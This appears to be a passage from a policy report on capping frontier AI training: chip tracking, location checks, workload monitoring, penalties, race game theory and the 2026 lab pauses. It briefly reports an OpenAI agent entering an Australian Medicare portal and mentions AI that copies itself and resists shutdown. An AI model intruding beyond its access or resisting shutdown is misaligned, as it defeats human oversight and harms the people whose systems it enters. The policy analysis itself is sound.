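Production is the easiest stage to monitor because so few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors use, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a modest number of sites could therefore count most new chips before they leave the factory.

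The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip through testing, packaging and sale until it was installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which calls its plan a "Compute Pause Button", adds production quotas, modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled drugs.

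So far, governments have only export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the controls don't provide a way to check who uses a chip after it is sold or whether a buyer in a third country has passed it on. International tracking and quotas are still only proposals. China has a growing chip industry, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so tracking and quotas would require China to admit foreign inspectors to its factories.

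### Registers and location checks

Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. States would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

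The chips already sold are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to particular data centres, though it looked only for large data centres.

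A nearly complete register could still miss enough chips to matter. A cluster of a thousand leading 2024 chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's cap on a training run. If the registers missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, about 200,000 would be unregistered, enough for 200 such clusters.

Chips could help to confirm their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known place. The chip would prove its identity with a cryptographic key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

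200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one might mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy.

The method uses features that advanced chips already have, and manufacturers could automate it by updating the chips' built-in software (firmware). But Scher and colleagues warn that owners could decline to install the update. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so a domestic ceiling would need a law that also covers chips used in the United States.

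### Gathering chips in monitored data centres

The treaty next requires every cluster above 16 H100s to be moved into a declared facility, also within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but a university with a few racks of chips might have to send them to a larger centre and use them remotely. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners under the Fifth Amendment if it took their chips.

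Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the treaty's cap. In about a week, it could perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer needs approval. Nearly all hobbyists would fall below the limit.

It would also be very hard to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power for 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues likewise think that finding 10,000 chips is probably easy and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, but they say it is unclear how hard it would be to find 1,000. A centre of 10,000 chips could reach the treaty's cap in about three days and 10^25 operations in a month. To find smaller centres, a government would depend on sales records, electricity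 bills, informants and searches.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of the system. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites among a growing number of ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would become more expensive but would still work.

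The study lists eight ways of finding hidden sites, including satellites, signals intelligence and whistleblower protection. It credits the draft treaty with six of them and the Pause Button proposal with none, even though Koopmanschap co-wrote that proposal. The Pause Button proposal relies on registers, licences and controls built into the chips, so the treaty is much better prepared for a country that hides some of its chips.

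### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is useful because its author, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, is an engineer who did not write any of the treaty proposals. He rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

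Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Data centres also meter their electricity. Software can use this data to recognise AI training, and in one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time. However, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

Software that identified AI training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy would still leave inspectors with many false alarms to check. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. The flags would help inspectors decide where to look, but a flag couldn't prove a violation by itself.

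The law could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required this for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term. A customer could still divide a project among several cloud companies, so they would have to share records.

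Counters inside the chips would provide more direct evidence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Stronger designs have been proposed but not built. One would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to disable the chip if it lacks a valid licence. These would take up only about half a per cent of an H100's transistors, but they would be physically exposed. Another design would seal the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but one successful attack on the second processor would defeat it.

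Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the second stage and think owners could retrofit chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

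The Pause Button proposal suggests a quicker version, called offline licensing. Each chip would perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until an authority renewed its licence. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a licence for 10^21 operations would last about 29 days. The authority could halt large-scale training within a month by refusing renewals. According to the proposal, manufacturers could introduce a firmware version within a year, but it would have little resistance to tampering.

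Counting each chip's work separately also doesn't show how much computation went into any one model, because a thousand chips that each perform 10^21 operations could have trained one model at the treaty's cap or a thousand small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore describes digital receipts that chips would pass on with their intermediate results. An inspector could add up the receipts to find the total for the finished model. This would also cover a model trained in stages, but it requires the secure processors that nobody has yet built.

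Until such hardware is available, the draft treaty relies on human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, after seeing the code and the data. Companies in each country would therefore have to show their methods to officials from the other. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but they could remember what they saw. Where no verification method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This would be reliable but expensive, because the same chips also run the permitted services.

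### Training across many small sites

Developers could also try to avoid monitoring by splitting one training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that this method could already produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold, although its extra cost makes it unattractive for now. The paper finds current technical countermeasures insufficient, but argues that chip registers, whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such training runs detectable again.

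This is fairly encouraging for a treaty that has all four, but less so for a national law based on developers' own reports, because such a law has no register to start from. The extra cost of training in more than one place is also a weak safeguard under a ceiling. Developers don't need to pay it today because they can legally train in one place, but a ban would give them a reason to.

### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

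A secret project needs staff, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that silence them, and offer them and their families asylum. The EU's general whistleblower rules already cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but neither would help an engineer in a secret government laboratory.

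The more people a secret project employs, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports the project that year is 87 per cent with 100 people (1 − 0.98^100), but 18 per cent with ten. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so outsiders might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But a state could choose loyal people and watch them closely, which would reduce each member's chance of reporting the project.

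To settle suspicions, the treaty's challenge inspections would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Until inspectors enter, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would make it hard to remove a room full of chips, but they would not make it hard to delete files.

The voting rule is a greater weakness. An inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the inspectorate collects and leaving them free to use their own spies and satellites. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious. Still, the surprise inspections would mainly bind countries without a seat on the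 council.

| Step | In use today | Prototype or close to ready | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track production | Export controls; company records | – | International tracking from factory to data centre; quotas |
| Register chips | Partial outside estimates | Location checks by signal delay | Compulsory international register; approval of transfers |
| Gather clusters | Satellite detection of large data centres | – | Compulsory move to declared sites |
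| Inspect workloads | Billing records; power meters; software that recognises training for cooperative customers | Customer identity checks; licences in firmware | Tamper-proof counters; foreign inspectors on site |
| Use insiders | EU and Californian whistleblower protection | – | International reporting channel with asylum; challenge inspections |

### How governments could lose the option

Most of this system would take years to build, and by then it might no longer work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) assumes a system like the draft treaty, which he co-wrote, and lists 15 developments that would make such a system harder to enforce or impossible to agree on.

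Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are the steady improvement of training methods and new approaches that need much less compute or get more from a finished model by running it for longer. He writes that limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. The other three are the development of dangerous models, their release, and the release of systems that can copy themselves to new computers and resist being shut down.

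He counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to monitor very small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure a rival country, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

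Six other developments would be hard to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where governments can't trace them and society's growing dependence on AI. The last four, which include the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. Barnett thinks governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they believed the alternative was a catastrophic race.

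He gives no date for a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. The Pause Button proposal takes its dates from a 2025 forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Ansari's independent assessment gives some support to the worry about timing. He expects that developing tamper-proof counters will take about as long as chip production stays concentrated enough to control.

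Barnett infers that governments should act early. Uncertainty alone can't justify this, since the effects of almost any technology are uncertain. The case depends largely on whether the early steps have as few drawbacks as he suggests. Tracking chips and funding research on monitoring probably do. But he also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing over the internet instead. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also give more power to the few companies that own the large data centres, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint.

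### What a fine can deter

A ceiling also needs penalties that outweigh the reward for breaking it. For a company that cares only about money, breaking the rule pays if:

gain > chance of detection × fine

Suppose breaking a ceiling carried the AI Act's fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of €900 million. If it had a 25 per cent chance of being caught and stood to earn an extra €2 billion by breaking the rule, the expected fine would be €225 million, about a ninth of the gain. Even certain detection would not deter the company, because it would still be €1.1 billion better off after paying the fine.

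A regulator could also take away the gain, for instance by forcing the company to withdraw the model before it earned anything. Breaking the rule would then pay only if:

(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × fine

This helps considerably when the gain is large, as the following figures for a €900 million fine show.

| Gain from breaking the rule | Detection chance needed, fine only | Detection chance needed, fine and loss of the gain |
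|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 11% | 10% |
| €500 million | 56% | 36% |
| €2 billion | No chance is high enough | 69% |
| €10 billion | No chance is high enough | 92% |

In practice, the fine could be well below the maximum, and the company might spend years contesting it. A fine based on turnover is also a weak deterrent for a young company. A laboratory with €100 million in revenue would face at most €15 million under the AI Act, even if investors would value a breakthrough at many billions. However, the calculation leaves out the risk that a company that broke the law would lose customers and staff.

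### Prison and dissolution

Prison deters differently because a company can't serve its executives' sentences. The executive who decides to break the rule also receives only a small part of the company's gain. Suppose the chance of detection is again 25 per cent, and prosecutors win convictions in 40 per cent of detected cases. The executive would then face a 10 per cent chance of prison. Few people would accept that risk for a larger bonus if the sentence could be 20 years, as under the Sanders–Casar bill.

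Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would therefore probably achieve less than hiring more inspectors. The threat of prison may also fail to deter someone who believes that his company must build superintelligence before a more dangerous rival does, and an executive can avoid prison by moving to a country that won't extradite him.

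Dissolution threatens the whole value of the company. If the company in the example is worth €300 billion, a 25 per cent chance of losing everything amounts to an expected loss of €75 billion, far more than the €2 billion gain. The threat would outweigh the gain as long as the company expected the government to dissolve more than about 3 per cent of detected offenders.

A government may hesitate to dissolve a company on which its army, hospitals and banks depend, and the company would know this. The threat of dissolution would also do little to deter a firm that was about to fail anyway. Dissolution alone would not remove the danger, because the model and the people who know how to build it would still exist. Someone would have to secure the model before the company's assets changed hands.

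None of these penalties works against a state. Against states, the draft treaty starts with visa bans and restrictions on trade and assets. As a last resort, it authorises cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries would probably be willing to enforce the rules against others. That may be too optimistic, since a leader can fear superintelligence but fear war with a nuclear power more.

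### When detection comes late

The calculations so far assume that penalties come soon enough to be effective. An incident from 2026 suggests how late detection can be. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August. The Australian government found out on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the intrusion, depending on the day in June it occurred.

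In that time, a cluster of 10,000 chips could have performed two or three training runs of 10^25 operations. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because a company can't report a problem before it knows about it. California's 15-day limit, for example, starts when the developer discovers an incident.

A forbidden training run would differ from this case because the company would know about it from the start, and a large run would use a conspicuous amount of electricity for weeks. Inspectors might notice it within days in a monitored data centre. Elsewhere, a delay of two or three months could give the company enough time to finish the model and copy it, which a later penalty couldn't undo. This is a strong reason to require approval before large runs instead of only punishing violations afterwards.

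### Models already released

A legal ceiling cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, and many of these were open. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the open models. Their treaty would instead ban large modifications to them by capping further training at 10^23 operations.

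The cap on further training would be much harder to police than the main one. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the treaty leaves unmonitored, needs two years to reach 10^24 operations, so it would reach 10^23 in about 73 days. Its owner could therefore exceed the cap within a few months. Regulators could lower the cluster limit to eight chips, a change Scher and colleagues consider possible, but this would only double the time, and inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters.

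Running the models would be easier still. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, and 16 H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so even those models would fit on an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues accepted this in the treaty because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That judgment looks less secure after METR's November 2026 finding that AI was already accelerating AI research, although it concerned Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public.

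A government could still make released models harder to use. It could order large websites to stop distributing a dangerous model and forbid cloud companies from running it. That would stop most businesses and casual users, but determined users would keep their copies. A ban on possession, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would allow prosecutors to charge people they happened to catch, but it would have to give everyone else time to delete their files.

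A ceiling has more effect on unreleased models. It could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or to keep the weights private above a certain level of capability. Such a rule needs no new hardware, because a regulator can see who publishes a model. But it has to be in place before the release, and it has to apply in every country with a capable developer, since a model published in one country is available in all the others within hours.

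## Competition and voluntary pauses

A developer that keeps to a limit while its rivals ignore it may lose customers, investors and influence over how others build AI. A shared ceiling therefore lasts only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it, or if someone imposes large enough penalties for breaking it. Simple game theory models show what that preference depends on, and several slowdowns in 2026 provide a little evidence about how real companies behave.

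### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to keep to a ceiling or race past it. They compete for a market worth 10 points, which they share equally if they make the same choice. A developer that races alone gets 8 points and leaves 2 for the other. Racing can also cause a disaster that destroys the market. The chance is zero if both hold back, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average. The numbers are invented, but they give A these expected payoffs:

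| | B keeps to the ceiling | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the ceiling | 5 | 1.4 |
| A races | 5.6 | 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3 points each, although each would have got 5 if both had kept to the ceiling. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so A and B won't keep to a ceiling that depends on goodwill.

Now suppose a disaster would also cost each developer 10 points that it already has, such as its other businesses or the lives of its staff. A's expected payoff falls by 3 points if one developer races and by 4 if both do:

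| | B keeps to the ceiling | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the ceiling | 5 | −1.6 |
| A races | 2.6 | −1 |

A should now hold back if B does, and race only if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Either outcome, a ceiling that both developers keep or a race, is stable once both expect it.

The two games differ in whether a developer gains by racing alone against a rival that holds back. With these numbers, it gains only if the extra loss from a disaster is below 2 points. A larger loss also lowers how confident each developer must be that the other will hold back. With an extra loss of 10 points, A should hold back if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that B will too. With a loss of 4 points, A would need to be about 67 per cent sure. Better information about the dangers could therefore make a ceiling easier to keep, if it convinced leaders that they had more to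 lose.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a matrix like the first one and disputes it. The paper argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. A country that believed this would be playing the second game, or something close to it.

A company and its government may face different payoffs, however. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a government has a whole population to protect, so the company might want to race even when its government would prefer a ceiling. A law can deter racing with penalties. In the first game, an expected penalty of more than 0.6 points removes the gain from racing alone, and one of more than 1.6 makes holding back the better choice even if the rival races. But a national law can't impose that penalty on a rival abroad.

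The prospect of a terrible disaster doesn't always make racers cautious either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that standard investment theory favours waiting when mistakes are expensive, but that earlier models counted only the money a failed investor would lose. The paper adds the damage from a catastrophe. In the game above, if B is already racing, A raises the risk by only 10 percentage points by joining, because B has created most of it. A would hold back whatever B did only if it stood to lose more than 16 points in a disaster. If joining added nothing to the risk, no loss would be large enough to deter A.

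### Several rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, extends the problem to any number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, in which each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

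A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, *d*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and winning that way would be worth about *s* − *d*. Losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as:

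(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

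Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams in their race model choose less safety the more they know about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team can see exactly how much caution it has to give up to win. This complicates the case for openness between developers. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In the race model, such scores could intensify competition unless a rule also stopped companies from acting on them.

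In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to another's choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) refines the model by letting people choose repeatedly. Pairs of participants picked safe or unsafe development in each round without knowing when the race would end. Their attitude to risk didn't fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind also pushed people towards unsafe development.

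*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how language models play such races, describes a two-player version. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine on average. Unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that the player will lose everything at the end, including the prize.

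In that game, an accident harms only the reckless player. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), makes the same assumption. A disaster from frontier AI could hurt everyone, which would give real developers even less reason to be careful. On the other hand, executives have lawyers, boards and years to think, unlike participants in an experiment. The experiment's more useful lesson is that reassurance matters. If people race because they fear falling behind, knowing that a rival has slowed down should help, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result concerns knowledge of how capable the rival is. A good monitoring system would therefore reveal as much as possible about compliance while keeping capabilities as private as it can.

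### What developers did without a law

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is largely what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, since a promise to stop alone becomes harder to keep as rivals get closer.

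The company still held back a model that same month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's later statement that Anthropic delayed its Mythos model from February to June. He wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Dropping the pledge let Anthropic decide case by case, so rivals can be less sure in advance whether it will stop.

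In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the two-week pause to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work, which it says had "a real competitive cost".

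OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The September pause didn't keep OpenAI's products off the market for long. By the second half of November, the Turkish outlet Webtekno was comparing Google's newest model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*.

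On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, in addition to dozens moved earlier.

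Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the delay, though far from all of it. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The blog notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable, because a false statement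 to investors can have legal consequences.

### What Google did meanwhile

Google released four models in its faster, cheaper Flash line in the 106 days to early September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's flagship line had not kept up, so the company gained little ground among the most capable models while OpenAI was paused in August.

Google released its stronger models in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four "Gemini 4 frontier models" since mid-October. Argon reached selected testers on 30 September and became generally available on 13 October, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026). Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) describes Carbon, which went to cybersecurity specialists on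 28 October and to the wider market on 10 November. Hydrogen followed within days, and Neon on 18 November.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* confirms that Neon ranked first on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It came third on the company's broader intelligence index, behind larger and slower models. Google also presents Hydrogen as a model for fast everyday work. It would be fairer to count three frontier models in about five weeks than four, but the pace is still remarkable.

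Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI's growing role in building its successors, but said people would keep oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

The release dates don't establish that Google exploited its rivals' restraint. Large models take months to prepare, so Google had probably begun work on most of these before the September pause, and it might have released them on the same days if nobody had slowed down. Google also delayed Carbon's general release slightly, giving it to defenders two weeks earlier.

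The slowdowns show that a large developer can stop some of its training for weeks and remain competitive, but not that it could do so for a year. The companies chose when to pause and for how long, so they could avoid the pauses that would have hurt them most. They also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to a ceiling. Better security protects a company's trade secrets, and a reputation for caution may please customers, staff and regulators. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of its announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

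Unlike a voluntary pause, a compulsory one could stop companies at the worst possible moment, but it would also stop their domestic rivals. OpenAI itself says that shared standards would protect cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down with other developers but that some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A law would remove that choice for developers within one country.

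### Whether development would move abroad

Opponents of a national ceiling argue that it would only give other countries the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind those countries are. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. He is a competitor, but his estimate fits the figure of around six months that Scher and colleagues gave in 2025. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, so open-weight models probably lag by at least as much.

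A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months. If a rule delayed each new generation of American models by a further 90 days and Chinese models were not delayed, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. With 60-day delays, a 12-month lead would disappear after six generations. These are worst cases for the waiting period that Amodei proposes, because researchers could continue to use older models during it.

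A fixed American ceiling at today's frontier would erase the American lead within a year if Chinese developers kept their present pace. They might slow down as they caught up, because following is easier than leading. A follower can copy published methods and train on a leader's outputs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly if China would have to push the frontier forward itself. Export controls on chips could widen that lead. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking coordination with China on safety.

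American companies could also move their research abroad, but doing so quickly would be hard because they depend on staff, power supplies and large data centres at home. A ceiling that covered sales as well as training would also deny them the American market. Relocation is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent ceiling than to a pause of a few months, and a much stronger one if the ceiling applies only to training on American soil.

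An agreement between the two governments would answer most of it, but neither has shown much interest in limits. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government was in effect describing the first game above, in which a country gains by racing whatever the other does.

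Later that month the two countries nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. A reporting channel could help in an assurance game, because each side would learn how seriously the other takes the danger, but it would help little if a government thinks it can win safely.

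An agreement between the United States and China would also leave out other countries with AI programmes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could afford frontier training today, so the agreement could hold for some time without them. The same paper warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. Voters can't judge a danger that companies and governments hide from them, so a race could weaken public education when it is most needed.

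### Whether the leaders want to shut out rivals

Critics often accuse Anthropic of protecting its own position when it calls for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, he argued that regulation would let frontier companies, with their many lawyers, write the rules and "close the club behind them".

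Albergotti (2025) concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei mean what they say about the dangers of AI. But even sincere executives may support rules that happen to suit their company, and rules can make everyone safer even when executives support them for cynical reasons.

Which companies are burdened most depends on the kind of rule. Audits and long approval procedures favour incumbents, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for them more easily than a newcomer can. Revenue thresholds like California's reduce that problem by exempting small companies from most duties. A fixed cap on training compute restricts the leaders most, because they want to train the largest models. But it also partly protects them, since a newcomer could catch up with them but not build anything larger. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore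 stronger against a conditional gate than against a fixed cap, especially if the companies already at the frontier help write the test.

Amodei's other positions count somewhat against the charge. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. According to thezvi, he also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted federal rules that suited it would probably ask for them to override stricter state laws and for its liability to be reduced. Le Pogam's other complaint is harder to answer. He says Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with the power to stop any frontier model would need courts, published standards and time limits to restrain it, no matter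 who had lobbied to create it.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei opposes a complete stop to AI development. He argues first that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models. If many organisations can build powerful AI, a careful one can reduce the total risk by getting the others to behave better, and its systems may help defend against systems that others build carelessly. A developer that stopped would lose this influence. He adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits, especially in medicine, are too great to give up.

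He uses the term "Race to the Top" for the way a careful company influences others. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. There is some evidence of such influence, since OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did.

thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He also thinks the evaluators haven't received all the access that the companies promised. Practices that cost little may spread this way, but there is less reason to expect it of a long pause, which would cost the imitator much more.

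The sharper disagreement is about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Amodei believes it is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would recognise that he was wrong. Someone who expects a disaster at a certain level of capability would think that waiting 60 to 90 days per generation only postpones it. Casar's call for a ban rests on a similar view.

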